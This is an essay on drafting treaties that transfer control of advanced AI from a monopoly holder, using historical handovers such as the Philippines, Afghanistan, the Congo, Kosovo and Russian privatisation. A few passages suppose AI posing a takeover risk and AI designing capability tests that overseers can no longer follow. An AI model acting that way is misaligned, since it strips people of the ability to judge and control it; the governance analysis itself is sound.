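The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898, and in the Jones Act of 1916 Congress promised independence as soon as the islands had a stable government. In December 1920, President Woodrow Wilson told Congress that Filipinos had met this condition. His successor, Warren Harding, sent Leonard Wood and W. Cameron Forbes to investigate, and in 1921 they advised that independence should wait, although the government in the islands had hardly changed since Wilson's statement.

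The Tydings–McDuffie Act of 1934 replaced the condition with a date. Filipinos would write a constitution and govern most of their own affairs as a Commonwealth for ten years, and independence would follow on the next 4 July. The Commonwealth began in November 1935, so independence was due on 4 July 1946.

Japan invaded the Philippines in December 1941 and occupied the islands for most of the next three years. The battle to retake Manila in early 1945 killed about 100,000 civilians and destroyed much of the city. Almost any test of readiness would have given Washington a respectable reason to wait. But Congress had passed a resolution in 1944 that let the president bring independence forward, and the United States left on the scheduled date.

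The Philippine case is good evidence that a date can survive a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that it can make a holder of power leave when it wants to stay. Many Americans wanted to be rid of the islands. During the Depression, farmers wanted tariffs on Philippine sugar and coconut oil, and opponents of immigration wanted to keep Filipinos out. The 1934 Act cut Filipino immigration to 50 people a year without waiting for independence. A project with a monopoly on superintelligence would have no comparable reason to give up power.

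Setting a date also left the economic terms of independence open to change. The 1934 Act limited how much Philippine sugar, coconut oil and cordage could enter the United States free of duty, while American goods continued to enter the Philippines freely. In April 1946, ten weeks before independence, Congress passed the Bell Trade Act, which offered eight years of free trade within quotas, followed by two decades of rising tariffs. In return, the Philippines could not change the value of its currency against the dollar without the American president's consent, and had to give Americans the same rights as Filipinos to exploit natural resources and run public utilities. It had to amend its constitution to comply. A companion law held back war damage payments above $500 until the Philippines accepted the trade agreement. Voters approved the amendment in March 1947, and Americans kept these "parity"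 rights until 1974.

Washington handed over power on the promised date, but used the recipient's need for reconstruction money to obtain concessions that would outlast that need. A holder of advanced AI would have more to bargain with. It could deliver the model weights on time but demand new terms for the chips, engineers and security needed to run them. The treaty would therefore have to list the support that comes with the transfer and forbid the holder to add conditions as the date approaches.

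### Fourteen months in Afghanistan

On 29 February 2020, in Doha, the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban, the movement it had been fighting in Afghanistan since 2001. The United States promised to withdraw all American and allied troops, along with their contractors, within 14 months, by 1 May 2021. It would cut its own troops to 8,600 in the first 135 days. The Taliban promised to stop al-Qaeda and other groups from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies, and to open talks with other Afghans. The Afghan government, which would have to defend the country afterwards, was not a party to the agreement.

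American officials called the withdrawal conditions-based because the agreement tied it to the Taliban's commitments, while the Taliban treated 1 May as a deadline. The drafting favoured the Taliban's reading. It set out the withdrawal in days, months and troop numbers, but described the Taliban's duties in general terms and listed a permanent ceasefire only as a subject for the later talks. The public text named nobody to judge whether the Taliban had complied. The United States cut its forces to 2,500 by January 2021, although fighting between Afghans continued and United Nations monitors reported that the Taliban remained close to al-Qaeda.

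In February 2021 the Afghanistan Study Group, a panel that Congress had set up, recommended staying past May and making the departure depend on progress towards peace. President Joe Biden instead announced in April that the troops would be out by 11 September, a date he later moved to 31 August. Kabul fell to the Taliban on 15 August.

An interim report published in May 2022 by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American spending watchdog, concluded that the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors was the most important single factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces. The United States made that decision first in the Doha agreement under Donald Trump and then in Joe Biden's announcement. The agreement had changed the war long before the last troops left. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019 but only 1,631 in 2020, and almost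 half of the 2020 strikes came in the two months before the signing. Afghan soldiers who had relied on those strikes lost confidence that anyone would come to help them.

SIGAR also blamed weaknesses that a longer stay might not have fixed. The United States had built an Afghan army that depended on foreign contractors to keep aircraft flying, and didn't expect the air force to sustain itself before 2030. President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists. After almost two decades and nearly $90 billion in security assistance, the forces still couldn't operate on their own. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a conditions-based withdrawal would have worked, but it does show how much harm a fixed date can do when the recipient depends on the holder and the holder stops helping before it leaves.

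SIGAR found that many Afghan officials also didn't believe the Americans would leave, and so did little to prepare. They had some reason for doubt, since Barack Obama had planned to withdraw nearly all troops by the end of 2016 and then kept about 8,400 in Afghanistan. Each postponed date makes the next one less believable, and a recipient that expects another delay has little reason to get ready.

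### The trouble with waiting for the right conditions

Biden argued that the United States could not keep extending its presence in Afghanistan in the hope of creating ideal conditions for leaving. The United Nations General Assembly had made the same argument about decolonisation in 1960, when it declared that a territory's lack of political or economic preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. Colonial governments had controlled the schools, the civil service and the police, and then cited the shortage of trained local people as a reason to stay.

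The more conditions a handover depends on, the longer it is likely to take and the easier it is for the current holder of power to delay. Suppose a treaty sets five conditions, and each has an 80% chance of holding in any given year, independently of the others and of what happened the year before. All five hold together in about a third of years, so the average wait is about three years. With ten such conditions, the average wait is more than nine years. If there are five and the holder can push one down to a 10% chance, the average wait grows to about 24 years. Real conditions tend to improve or worsen together, which would shorten these waits, but the holder still needs to spoil only one.

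The two kinds of trigger also differ in what happens when nobody acts. With a condition, the holder stays in charge until the people who want a transfer prove their case, whereas with a date, control moves unless the holder persuades somebody to stop it. A date is therefore safer when the holder wants to stay, but more dangerous when the recipient isn't ready.

Drafters can combine a date that binds the holder to go with conditions that speed the departure or change which recipient takes over. The 2025 terms for OpenAI's research used a condition to allow an earlier end, with Microsoft's rights ending on verification or in 2030, "whichever is first". If the phrase had been "whichever is later", a missing verification could have extended those rights without limit. Forethought's draft treaty has a similar outer date for settling permanent arrangements. Where drafters allow extensions, they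 can make each one shorter than the last. If the first lasts at most 12 months and each later one at most half as long as the one before, the total will stay under 24 months however many the holder obtains. The recipients or an outside judge should grant any extensions.

### When the deadline passes and nobody has agreed

Some triggers only start a negotiation, which can fail. The interim terms of Intelsat, the satellite organisation, set out a careful plan for negotiating permanent terms but did not plan for the talks failing. The 1964 text, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements within a year of the first global system becoming operational, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. Its report had to represent all shades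 of opinion and consider several options, including keeping the interim arrangements for good. The United States then had three months to call a conference. The parties were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970, but permanent terms did not replace the interim ones until 1973.

The early steps went to plan. Delegates met in Washington in February and March 1969, and the *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969) includes the committee's report. But governments could not sign the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) until August 1971, and it took effect on 12 February 1973, three years after the target.

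Under Article XV of the interim agreement, the old terms stayed in effect until the new ones replaced them. This kept the satellites running, but it also kept the American company COMSAT as manager and left the United States with by far the largest vote. Membership grew from 11 countries to more than 80 under the interim terms, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, an archival record. Countries outside the original list could together take no more than 17% of the shares, so the American share could shrink by only about a sixth, however many joined. Under the text, delay did not hurt the United States, but it had other reasons to settle, including its need for foreign ground stations and every member's right to withdraw on three months' notice. A power holder without such reasons would have an incentive to let the talks drag on if the old terms continued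 in the meantime.

The same agreement had a way to break deadlocks, but only on minor matters. Major decisions needed votes that exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points, which forced the United States to find partners. If the committee couldn't agree within sixty days on certain questions about the first satellites, the margin fell to 8.5 points. Drafters of a handover could apply the same idea to the permanent terms. The recipients might need three-quarters of the votes to agree on those terms in the first year and a smaller majority in the second, so that no small group could block a settlement indefinitely. The holder's votes shouldn't count towards this, or it could block a settlement itself.

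If even the lower majority is out of reach, the terms need a fallback that takes effect automatically, such as equal shares for a larger group. In the meantime, somebody has to guard the weights and run the systems that hospitals and power grids depend on. The holder could do this as a caretaker, with no right to train more capable models, build weapons or sign long contracts after the due date. Losing those powers would give the holder a reason to finish the talks. Drafters would have to define the caretaker's powers as carefully as the trigger, because the holder could otherwise describe almost anything as maintenance.

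### A trigger that calls a meeting

In 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought proposed that reaching a threshold should trigger a constitutional-style convention. The United States would commit in advance to pausing development of the most advanced AI for one month once an intelligence explosion was about to begin. During that month, it would host talks on treaties for the issues ahead, including limits on AI development, claims to resources in space, the rights of digital minds and the protection of democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well.

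MacAskill combines a test with a decision. A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had crossed the threshold, using benchmarks of AI ability, AI investment figures and broader economic indicators as guidelines. The convention should come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and while other countries can still threaten the leading country, for instance by refusing to supply essential equipment. But it should also come late enough that politicians can see what is about to happen and that AI can help the delegates think.

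Drafters can use a sensitive, imprecise test to open talks and require strict evidence only for the transfer of power itself, because opening talks too early does much less harm than transferring power too early. If the panel declares too early, the world loses a month of AI progress but gains some practice at negotiating, whereas Microsoft could have lost rights worth billions of dollars if the OpenAI clause had been triggered too early. Forethought's design for an international project, also by MacAskill, is similarly meant to avoid locking in major decisions wherever possible.

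The proposal has weaknesses, most of which MacAskill raises. If progress goes from ordinary to overwhelming in days, the convention will meet too late, though governments could agree beforehand that the pause starts automatically. If the leader is only a few months ahead, a month's pause would give up much of its lead. If no explosion comes, governments may neglect slower dangers while they wait for the signal. A leading country could also ignore whatever the convention agreed. MacAskill replies that it might keep its word, or that the treaties could include means of enforcement, such as requiring further development to happen in an international project. The first reply relies on goodwill, which a locked-in handover is supposed to make unnecessary. The second returns to the question of what the holder of power would be unable to undo.

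MacAskill also suggests that AI researchers could agree among themselves to stop work if the United States broke its promise to pause. This threat is strongest while the research depends on people, so if the panel makes its declaration late, stopping work will have little effect.

### Signs that a trigger has gone stale

One early sign that a trigger is failing is that the parties argue about what it means instead of whether it has happened. Microsoft and OpenAI had reached that point when Microsoft worried that a single strong model might count as AGI. Another sign is that the parties keep the trigger but remove its consequences. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms so that AGI would no longer end Microsoft's rights to models and products, and within six months they had removed the trigger. Parties who still believed in the test would have had more reason to repair it.

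Whether people prepare for a handover can also show whether they expect it to happen. Afghan commanders who expected the Americans to stay, like Microsoft executives who thought AGI a fantasy, planned as if the trigger would never go off. If a recipient hasn't hired engineers or secured a building for the weights two years before the due date, it may be incompetent or it may have concluded that the date won't be kept, and someone should find out which.

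Changes in what the judges can see matter as much. A capability test works only if the testers have access to the holder's strongest systems. If the holder starts keeping its best models for internal use, or its AI starts designing tests that the panel can no longer follow, the trigger may look sound on paper even though nobody can apply it.

Drafters can make an outdated trigger easier to spot by recording the assumptions behind it. Suppose they chose a five-year date because they expected no AI system to run a chip factory unaided before the fourth year. If a system does so in the second year, everyone can see that the date rests on a mistaken forecast, and the recipients can call for a review without first having to prove bad faith. If the trigger is a test, drafters would record the danger it is a proxy for, and a yearly review would check how well the test still matches that danger.

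Both the holder and a recipient that wants control sooner will be tempted to call any inconvenient trigger outdated. They may be right, but their complaints need independent evidence. A complaint deserves more trust when it comes from a party that would gain from leaving the trigger unchanged, such as a recipient that asks to postpone its own inheritance.

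## Choosing who receives control and checking that they are ready

A handover date can force the holder to give up power without ensuring that the recipient is fit to take over. The recipient may be unready, meaning it lacks the staff, money or working decision-making process it needs to use the control it receives. Or it may be captured, meaning it can use that control but does so on somebody else's behalf.

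These faults need different checks. To find out whether a recipient is ready, an inspector asks whether its engineers can run the systems and guard the weights, and whether its council has ever settled a serious dispute. To find out whether somebody has captured it, the inspector asks who appoints its leaders, who pays them and whose information they rely on. A captured recipient can pass the readiness check because whoever captured it may have lent it excellent staff.

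### Five months' notice in the Congo

Belgium took over the Congo in 1908 and for most of the next fifty years had no plan to leave. In 1955 a Belgian academic, Jef Van Bilsen, proposed a thirty-year timetable for independence, which many Belgians thought recklessly short. Riots in the capital, Léopoldville, in January 1959 changed their minds. The government promised independence without saying when, and on 27 January 1960 it agreed with Congolese politicians that independence would come on 30 June.

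The Belgian Congo had five months to create a government before independence. Its first university had opened only in 1954, and histories usually put the number of Congolese graduates at independence at sixteen, or at most under thirty. Congolese held three of the nearly 5,000 senior posts in the civil service. The army had about 25,000 Congolese soldiers and roughly a thousand officers, all Belgian.

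The plan was for the Belgians to stay in their jobs and work for the new state. On 5 July the army's commander, General Émile Janssens, told soldiers who expected promotion that independence would change nothing for them, and wrote this on a blackboard. A mutiny began that day. Soldiers attacked Europeans, and most Belgian officials fled within weeks. Belgium sent in troops on 10 July without the Congolese government's consent, and on 11 July the richest province, Katanga, declared independence. By mid-September the president and the prime minister had dismissed each other, and the army's chief of staff, Joseph Mobutu, had seized power for the first time.

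Katanga had the opposite fault from the rest of the country. It worked rather well because Belgian officers commanded its forces, Belgian advisers sat in its ministries, and the Belgian mining company Union Minière paid it the taxes that the central government was expecting. Anyone ranking the provinces by administrative ability in August 1960 would have put Katanga first.

Preparing differently for the same date looks more promising than delaying the handover. More years would have produced more graduates and some trained officers, but Belgium, which had trained almost nobody so far, would still have been in charge. It is also doubtful that Belgium could have stayed much longer, since people in the lower Congo were already refusing to pay taxes and few Belgians wanted a war like the one France was fighting in Algeria. The soldiers' complaint was about who commanded them, and Belgium could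 have begun promoting Congolese sergeants that spring. Instead, the new government did it in a few days in July, during the mutiny. One of the men it promoted then was Mobutu, who took power in 1965 and kept it until 1997.

A recipient of advanced AI could receive the weights on time and still rely on the holder's engineers to run them. So a drafter might ask how many systems the recipient could keep running if all the holder's employees left on the first day. The number will probably be low for any recipient that has never run such systems, and the terms should require the holder to start raising it years before the handover.

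### Six years in South Sudan

South Sudan had far more time. In January 2005 a peace agreement ended 22 years of war between Sudan's government in Khartoum and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement (SPLM), the main rebel group in the south. Under the agreement, the SPLM would govern the south for an interim period of six years, and southerners would vote on independence six months before it ended. The vote took place on schedule in January 2011, nearly 99% chose independence, and the new country became independent on 9 July.

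Several issues were still unsettled when South Sudan became independent. A joint committee was supposed to mark the border in the first six months of the agreement, but the two sides were still arguing about it. The district of Abyei never held its planned vote on joining the south because the sides couldn't agree on who was entitled to vote. In January 2012 South Sudan shut down its oil wells, the source of about 98% of its government's revenue, in a dispute over what Khartoum charged for the pipeline. That spring the two countries fought along the border.

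But the war that ruined the country was a civil war. President Salva Kiir dismissed his vice-president, Riek Machar, in July 2013, and on 15 December fighting broke out between soldiers loyal to each man. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated that the war had caused nearly 400,000 deaths by April 2018.

The case for delay is weaker in South Sudan than in the Congo. Kiir's and Machar's factions had fought each other in the 1990s, and southern leaders had kept the peace since largely by putting rival commanders and their fighters on the government's payroll. A few more years of oil money would have prolonged this arrangement without obviously changing it. Postponing the vote might also have restarted the war with Khartoum. And if independence had required an agreed border, Khartoum, which stood to lose most of its oil, could have blocked independence by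 never agreeing to one.

The most important problem in southern Sudan was that no leader there had yet lost a contested vote for the top job and accepted the result. An inspector checking the agreement's unfinished business would have found the disputes over the border and Abyei but missed this. For a council due to control AI, the equivalent question is whether it has ever ruled against its strongest member and had that member comply. The council could test this before the handover by deciding something that matters, such as how to divide the project's computing power.

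Leaving the outcome open also hindered preparation. The 2005 agreement committed both sides to making unity attractive, so for six years nobody could officially build a southern state for its own sake. Deciding later who receives control and in what shares has advantages, but a body that may never receive control has less reason to hire the people it would need if it did.

### Russia: choosing owners in a hurry

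Russia's privatisation in the 1990s is a better case for studying capture, because the people who ended up in control were mostly capable of running what they received. When Anatoly Chubais took over the state property agency in late 1991, the government owned almost all of industry. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, explain the thinking behind the programme, on which they advised. Politicians had used state firms to pursue their own aims, such as keeping people in unnecessary jobs, and new owners would make that more expensive. Owners would also become a group of taxpayers who opposed further interference. Speed mattered because a slow programme would bring the public few benefits and win the reformers little support. The economists thought that slowing it more than its opponents already would was the same as stopping it.

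At the Carnegie Endowment (1999), Chubais conceded that his privatisation method could fairly be described as "Bolshevik-style", carried out quickly and without public support. He said he had used every minute of every day to privatise.

Every citizen could pick up a voucher for 25 rubles, about five American cents, and by the end of January 1993 Russians had collected almost 97% of them. People could sell their vouchers or exchange them for shares at auctions. But before a firm's shares reached an auction, its workers and managers chose one of three packages for themselves. In 78% of the firms registered by July 1993, they chose the package that let them buy 51% of the voting shares, at a price far below what the assets were worth after high inflation. On average, the firms that went to auction sold about 22% of their shares that way.

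*After the Big Bang (2004)* reports that Russia turned 14,000 medium and large enterprises, 70% of its industry, into joint-stock companies by July 1994. Because workers and outsiders each held small stakes, managers in effect controlled most of the employee-owned firms. Boycko and colleagues had expected this. They called the concessions to managers enormous. The most important was that the programme did not force a large outside shareholder on them. Without that concession, they thought, managers would have made privatisation impossible.

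The recipients were officially 150 million citizens, but in practice they were largely the people who already ran the factories. An AI enforcer instructed to deliver a voucher to every citizen would have done so and reported success. To detect the problem, someone would have had to ask, a year or two later, who could dismiss the managers.

### Loans for shares

The most notorious part of the programme came afterwards, in 1995, when the government was short of cash and faced an election the following June that the Communists seemed likely to win. It borrowed about $800 million from a few businessmen and, as security, let them manage its stakes in 12 large companies, including the oil firms Yukos and Sibneft. If the state hadn't repaid by September 1996, the lenders could auction the stakes and keep 30% of any profit. The state didn't repay, and the lenders sold the stakes, usually to themselves.

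*"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) describes how the lenders ran the auctions. Winners were often front companies for the auctioneer, and bids came in just above the minimum. One auction took place in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won. Disqualified bidders sometimes tore open their envelopes to show they had offered tens of millions of dollars more than the winner.

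Treisman describes two features of the deal that bear on irreversibility. The lenders could sell the shares only after the election, which gave them a strong reason to make sure that Boris Yeltsin won it. After his victory, the government could have raised the $800 million, taken back the shares and sold them for more, since the market price of several had risen considerably. It never did, and one of the lenders, Vladimir Potanin, joined the government. Treisman guesses that Yeltsin's heart trouble distracted everyone, and he notes that no concrete allegation of a bribe has surfaced. Even if there was no bribery, the people who could have used the state's right to reverse the transfer were too busy, or too weak, to fight the new owners.

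### Did privatisation fail?

Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid mass privatisation, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they came to think that it leads to massive self-dealing unless the country already has good ways of preventing it. Russia didn't have them, and managers and controlling shareholders could take companies' money for themselves. In their view, selling the largest firms cheaply made matters worse, because the buyers brought their self-dealing habits with them and used their new wealth to block laws that would have restrained them. They thought Russia should have built courts, regulators and company law before privatising, or at least while doing so.

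Treisman, who has often written with Shleifer, defends the outcome but concedes that the process looked corrupt. At market prices in October 1995, three bankers received a combined discount of about $185 million on Yukos, Sibneft and Norilsk Nickel. The Soviet-era managers of two other oil companies, LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, got a discount of $542 million on shares in their own firms. Large discounts are also normal when states sell companies, and they averaged about 34% in a study of ten emerging markets. Between 1999 and 2003, oil output rose 62% in the firms that went to the bankers, 46% in the two that stayed with their managers and 15% in three state-owned firms.

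The defenders' best point is that the state was a poor guardian of these companies. Treisman finds the most serious asset-stripping in firms where the state kept a large stake, such as the gas company Gazprom and the airline Aeroflot, and argues that the need to stop such theft was one of the main reasons to hurry. According to a Cato Institute review of 25 years of reform in ex-communist countries, elites who argued for gradual change often wanted time to enrich themselves. Anyone who argues for waiting for better institutions has to explain who would have been in charge in the meantime.

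Those oil figures don't show whether anyone captured the recipients, however, because a captured recipient can still be very productive. Kraakman and colleagues worried partly about what the new owners did to the government, and rising oil output is not evidence about that. The participants also disagreed about the politics. In a debate published by PBS, the former prime minister Yegor Gaidar thought the risk of a Communist victory far outweighed the scheme's obvious faults. The opposition economist Grigory Yavlinsky thought the scheme had entrenched criminal capitalism, and that its supporters may have exaggerated the danger. Scholars also dispute which countries Russia should be compared with. Shleifer and Treisman argued in 2005 that Russia was normal for a middle-income country, comparing it with countries like Mexico and Argentina. Leeson and Trumbull replied in *Comparing Apples* that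 the fair comparison is with other post-socialist countries, which started from a similar place.

The transfer also proved less permanent than its designers hoped. After 2003 the Russian state broke up Yukos through tax claims, and the state oil company Rosneft took over much of it. The reformers had made it hard for a Communist government to undo privatisation in 1996, but they hadn't protected property from the state, and many Russians felt little sympathy for owners who had acquired their companies that way. A fast transfer can prevent reversal for a while, but recipients the public regards as illegitimate remain easy to attack.

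### Why the holder shouldn't grade the recipient

There seem to be good reasons to test recipients before giving them any control, but the current holder is usually the one who knows how to run the test, and it can use the result to justify staying in power.

In paragraph 3 of Resolution 1514, adopted on 14 December 1960 by 89 votes to none, the United Nations General Assembly declared that unpreparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence. Nine countries abstained, including Belgium, whose former colony, the Congo, had been falling apart for five months. In a United Nations committee debate on ending colonial rule, one delegate argued that if the ruling powers had failed to give territories adequate infrastructure, the territories should become independent and then ask for international help.

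Outsiders can seldom tell an honest reason for delay from a pretext. This is presumably why the delegates wrote "never", although the word "pretext" might seem to allow honest delays.

The holder of an AI monopoly would have even better excuses for delay than a colonial government, because the standard for readiness could keep rising. Suppose the test is whether the recipient's engineers can safely run the holder's most advanced system, and the holder replaces that system every three months. The recipient might always be ready to run last year's system but never the current one. The holder could delay the handover this way without cheating, just by continuing to improve its systems.

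The UN set a test of Kosovo's readiness for independence that nobody could fairly pass. After NATO's bombing drove Serbian forces out in 1999, a UN mission ran the province, though Serbia remained legally sovereign. Most people there were Albanians who wanted independence. From 2002 the mission's policy was "standards before status", under which Kosovo had to meet standards in areas such as the rule of law, minority rights and the economy before anyone would discuss independence. The mission controlled the police and the courts, so it was partly judging its own work. Other standards depended on Serbs returning to their homes and on dialogue with Serbia's government, which wanted Kosovo to fail.

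In March 2004, rioting Albanians attacked Serbs and other minorities. Nineteen people died and thousands lost their homes. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, then asked the Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide for a review, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 November 2004 from the Secretary-General* (2004). A second Eide review in 2005 found uneven progress on the standards but recommended starting the talks anyway, and the UN Security Council (2005) agreed in October. The United States, which had supported the old policy, had already announced a "new stage" in May, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

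Oberg and Mitic (2005), in *Kosovo*, complained that the province had failed the tests set as a precondition for talks and was getting the talks anyway. They had a point, because dropping a condition a year and a half after a riot can suggest that rioting works. But keeping it would have left Kosovo waiting for standards it couldn't reach alone, and the wait was making people angrier. Kosovo declared independence in 2008 under an international overseer who could annul its laws and who stayed until 2012. Serbia still doesn't recognise it.

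The only consequence of failing the standards was more waiting, so the UN had to choose between holding on indefinitely and giving up its own test. A treaty on AI could attach other consequences to failure. If the recipient fails an inspection, the holder might have to send more trainers, an overseer might watch the recipient for its first two years, or control might pass to a reserve recipient named in the treaty. The holder would leave on the same day in every case, so it would gain nothing from a bad report. The recipient could still be hopeless, but people who reported this would be less likely to be doing so because they wanted to keep power.

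### Shares that stop fitting

When control passes to several recipients together, the terms also have to say how much each one gets. Forethought wants countries' votes to reflect their size at the start and then stay fixed. It rejects one vote per country because about 100 smaller countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. That seems undemocratic and would discourage the United States, whose participation matters most, from joining. It rejects one vote per person because a country could then gain power by adding digital citizens.

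Suppose two countries begin with 100 million people each, and one stays the same size while the other doubles its population every year. After five years the second has 3.2 billion people. With one vote per person, it holds 97% of the votes. With shares fixed at the start, it still holds 50%, and each of its citizens counts for one thirty-second as much as a citizen of the other country. Forethought concedes this disproportion. How bad it is depends on whether the new citizens have interests that deserve a vote. If they are copies of an AI model that a government made to win elections, the fixed rule has rightly stopped it from gaining votes that way. But the rule has denied most of the population a fair vote if the new citizens are people, or digital minds that can suffer.

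Lebanon's terms for sharing power slowly became outdated as its population changed. An unwritten pact of 1943 gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five that went to Muslims, roughly in line with a 1932 census. The Muslim population grew faster, and the country never held another full census, partly because the results would have upset the bargain. Civil war broke out in 1975. It had many causes, including the arrival of Palestinian armed groups, but the division of seats was one of the grievances. The settlement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats, a ratio that is now also out of date.

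At Intelsat, the satellite organisation, members' voting shares changed with how much they used the system, according to Forethought. Members were buying telephone circuits, and none would have bought huge numbers they didn't need just to win a vote. Under a similar rule for AI, the leading power could probably afford to use the most computing power whether it needed it or not.

One compromise is to recalculate the shares at intervals and limit each change. If the parties revised them every five years and no share could grow by more than a tenth of its size at each revision, the fast-growing country in the example would go from 50% to 55%, then 60.5%, then just under two-thirds after fifteen years. This would give the others time to react without freezing the shares, but it wouldn't protect them from a country that planned to wait. The drafters would also have to decide who counts as a person,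 which most treaties have never needed to define.

The starting shares deserve as much suspicion as later ones. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes votes in proportion to investment, with 52% for the United States. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones would need two-thirds of the votes plus the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone and block major ones. It may not be willing to join an interim project on weaker terms. But if the permanent terms kept the same shares, the project would hand control largely to the United States, which already had most of it.

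### What the safeguards cost

Transferring control in stages lets the recipient learn while somebody can still help. The Panama Canal is an example. In 1977 the United States signed a treaty to give Panama the canal at the end of 1999. From 1979 a commission ran the canal, with five Americans and four Panamanians on its board. The top manager was an American with a Panamanian deputy until 1990, when a Panamanian took the top job and an American became deputy. Panamanians took over more of the skilled jobs each year and made up well over 90% of the staff by the time of the transfer, after which the canal kept working.

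By 1989 a dictator, Manuel Noriega, controlled Panama, and President George H. W. Bush refused to accept his choice of canal manager. American troops invaded that December and removed Noriega. The invasion had several motives, but it is an uncomfortable precedent because the holder of power decided that the wrong people were leading the recipient and replaced them by force. The final handover date didn't change, though, and a Panamanian took over the canal's top job on schedule.

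The Panama Canal handover could take twenty years because a canal changes slowly. What a Panamanian pilot learned in 1985 was still useful in 1999, but an engineer who trained on an AI system two years before a handover might find that system obsolete. A staged handover also usually leaves the holder in charge of the decisive powers until the end, unless the drafters transfer the powers to stop things first. In Forethought's design, for example, leaders from every founding member could use kill switches in the project's data centres, which would be spread across member countries, and each member would keep part of the encrypted weights. Recipients that had such powers from the beginning would depend less on the holder's goodwill at the end, but any one of them could threaten to switch off systems that others rely on.

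A trial period works less well for AI than for most things, because a recipient that has had the weights for a month may have copied them. The trial therefore has to take place before the holder hands over the weights, for example by letting the recipient's staff run the systems on the holder's computers for six months. This would reveal a lack of skill but not capture, since a captured recipient has every reason to behave well until the trial ends. Someone also needs the power to fail the recipient, and if that is the holder, it could use the trial to keep control.

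Dividing control among several recipients does help against capture, at the price of deadlock. Suppose there are five, each with a 20% chance of capture, independently of the others and all by the same interest. The number whose agreement is needed to use the weights makes a large difference:

| Recipients who must agree | Chance that captured ones can act alone | Chance that captured ones can block the rest |
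|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

With a single recipient, the chance of capture would be 20%. Requiring three of five recipients to agree seems sensible if a blockage is as bad as a seizure, and requiring four of five if a seizure is much worse. But these figures depend heavily on the recipients being captured independently. If there is also a 10% chance that something captures all five at once, the risk of a seizure under the four-of-five rule rises from 0.7% to almost 11%. One obvious common cause would be AI systems trained by the holder. If all five councils take advice from them, five recipients may be little safer than one.

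The last safeguard is to have someone other than the holder judge whether the recipient is ready. The choice of judge can change the result. When a new American president sent new investigators to the Philippines, they reached a different conclusion about its readiness. Kosovo had a better judge in Eide, an outsider to the UN mission who was willing to recommend abandoning the mission's main policy, although he reported to the same secretary-general as the mission did. Drafters can go further and choose judges with nothing to gain. Anthropic, for example, gave the power to elect directors to a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares. Drafters can also bar judges from working for the holder or any recipient afterwards.

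An independent judge still sees only what the parties let it see, and others have reason to capture it. Both problems would shrink if the judge could decide only which recipient takes over and how much help that recipient needs, with no power to let the holder stay. An interest that captured the judge could still pick a bad recipient from the treaty's list, so the list needs as much care as the choice of judge. The judge also has to assess more than numbers, since an inspector who counted only Afghanistan's soldiers and aircraft would have missed the army's dependence on foreign contractors.

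## Deciding what may never be changed

A holder that can't win over whoever decides whether the recipient is ready may try to rewrite the treaty instead. Drafters can guard against this with an entrenched clause, which is harder to change than the rest of the document. The strictest kind is an eternity clause, which the document's amendment procedure cannot change. National constitutions are the best place to study these clauses, because some are more than two centuries old and people have tried many ways of getting round them. But they are an imperfect guide to a handover, since judges can soften an old constitution by reinterpreting it and an AI enforcer might not.

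Eternity clauses have spread quickly. Yaniv Roznai, a legal scholar, reports in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* that 17% of constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944 had unamendable provisions, compared with 27% of those enacted between 1945 and 1988 and 53% of those enacted between 1989 and 2013.

*Constitutional Handcuffs* distinguishes three purposes of unamendable clauses: preserving something a country already has, committing it to becoming something new, and reconciling hostile groups. In a handover treaty, an unamendable duty to leave would commit the holder to a new arrangement, while unamendable shares would serve to reconcile the recipients.

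### Germany: principles that parliament can't amend

On 23 March 1933 the German parliament let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. The Enabling Act got the two-thirds majority it needed, by 444 votes to 94, with stormtroopers in the hall and the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding. The Nazis could then claim to have ended the Weimar Republic legally. The Act was to expire after four years, and the cabinet's laws were not to affect the existence of either chamber of parliament. But within a year the cabinet had abolished the chamber that represented the states, and in 1937 a parliament without any opposition renewed the Act.

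The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, had this history in mind when they wrote Article 79(3). It forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity and human rights. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic, federal and social state whose government must obey the law.

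Thomas Dehler, later West Germany's first justice minister, wanted the eternity clause in its constitution to deny the next dictator a "mask of legality", though he didn't expect it to stop one. An eternity clause in a handover treaty would similarly prevent a holder that stayed on from pretending that it had merely amended the terms. Other countries would know at once that it had broken them, but they would still need some way to respond.

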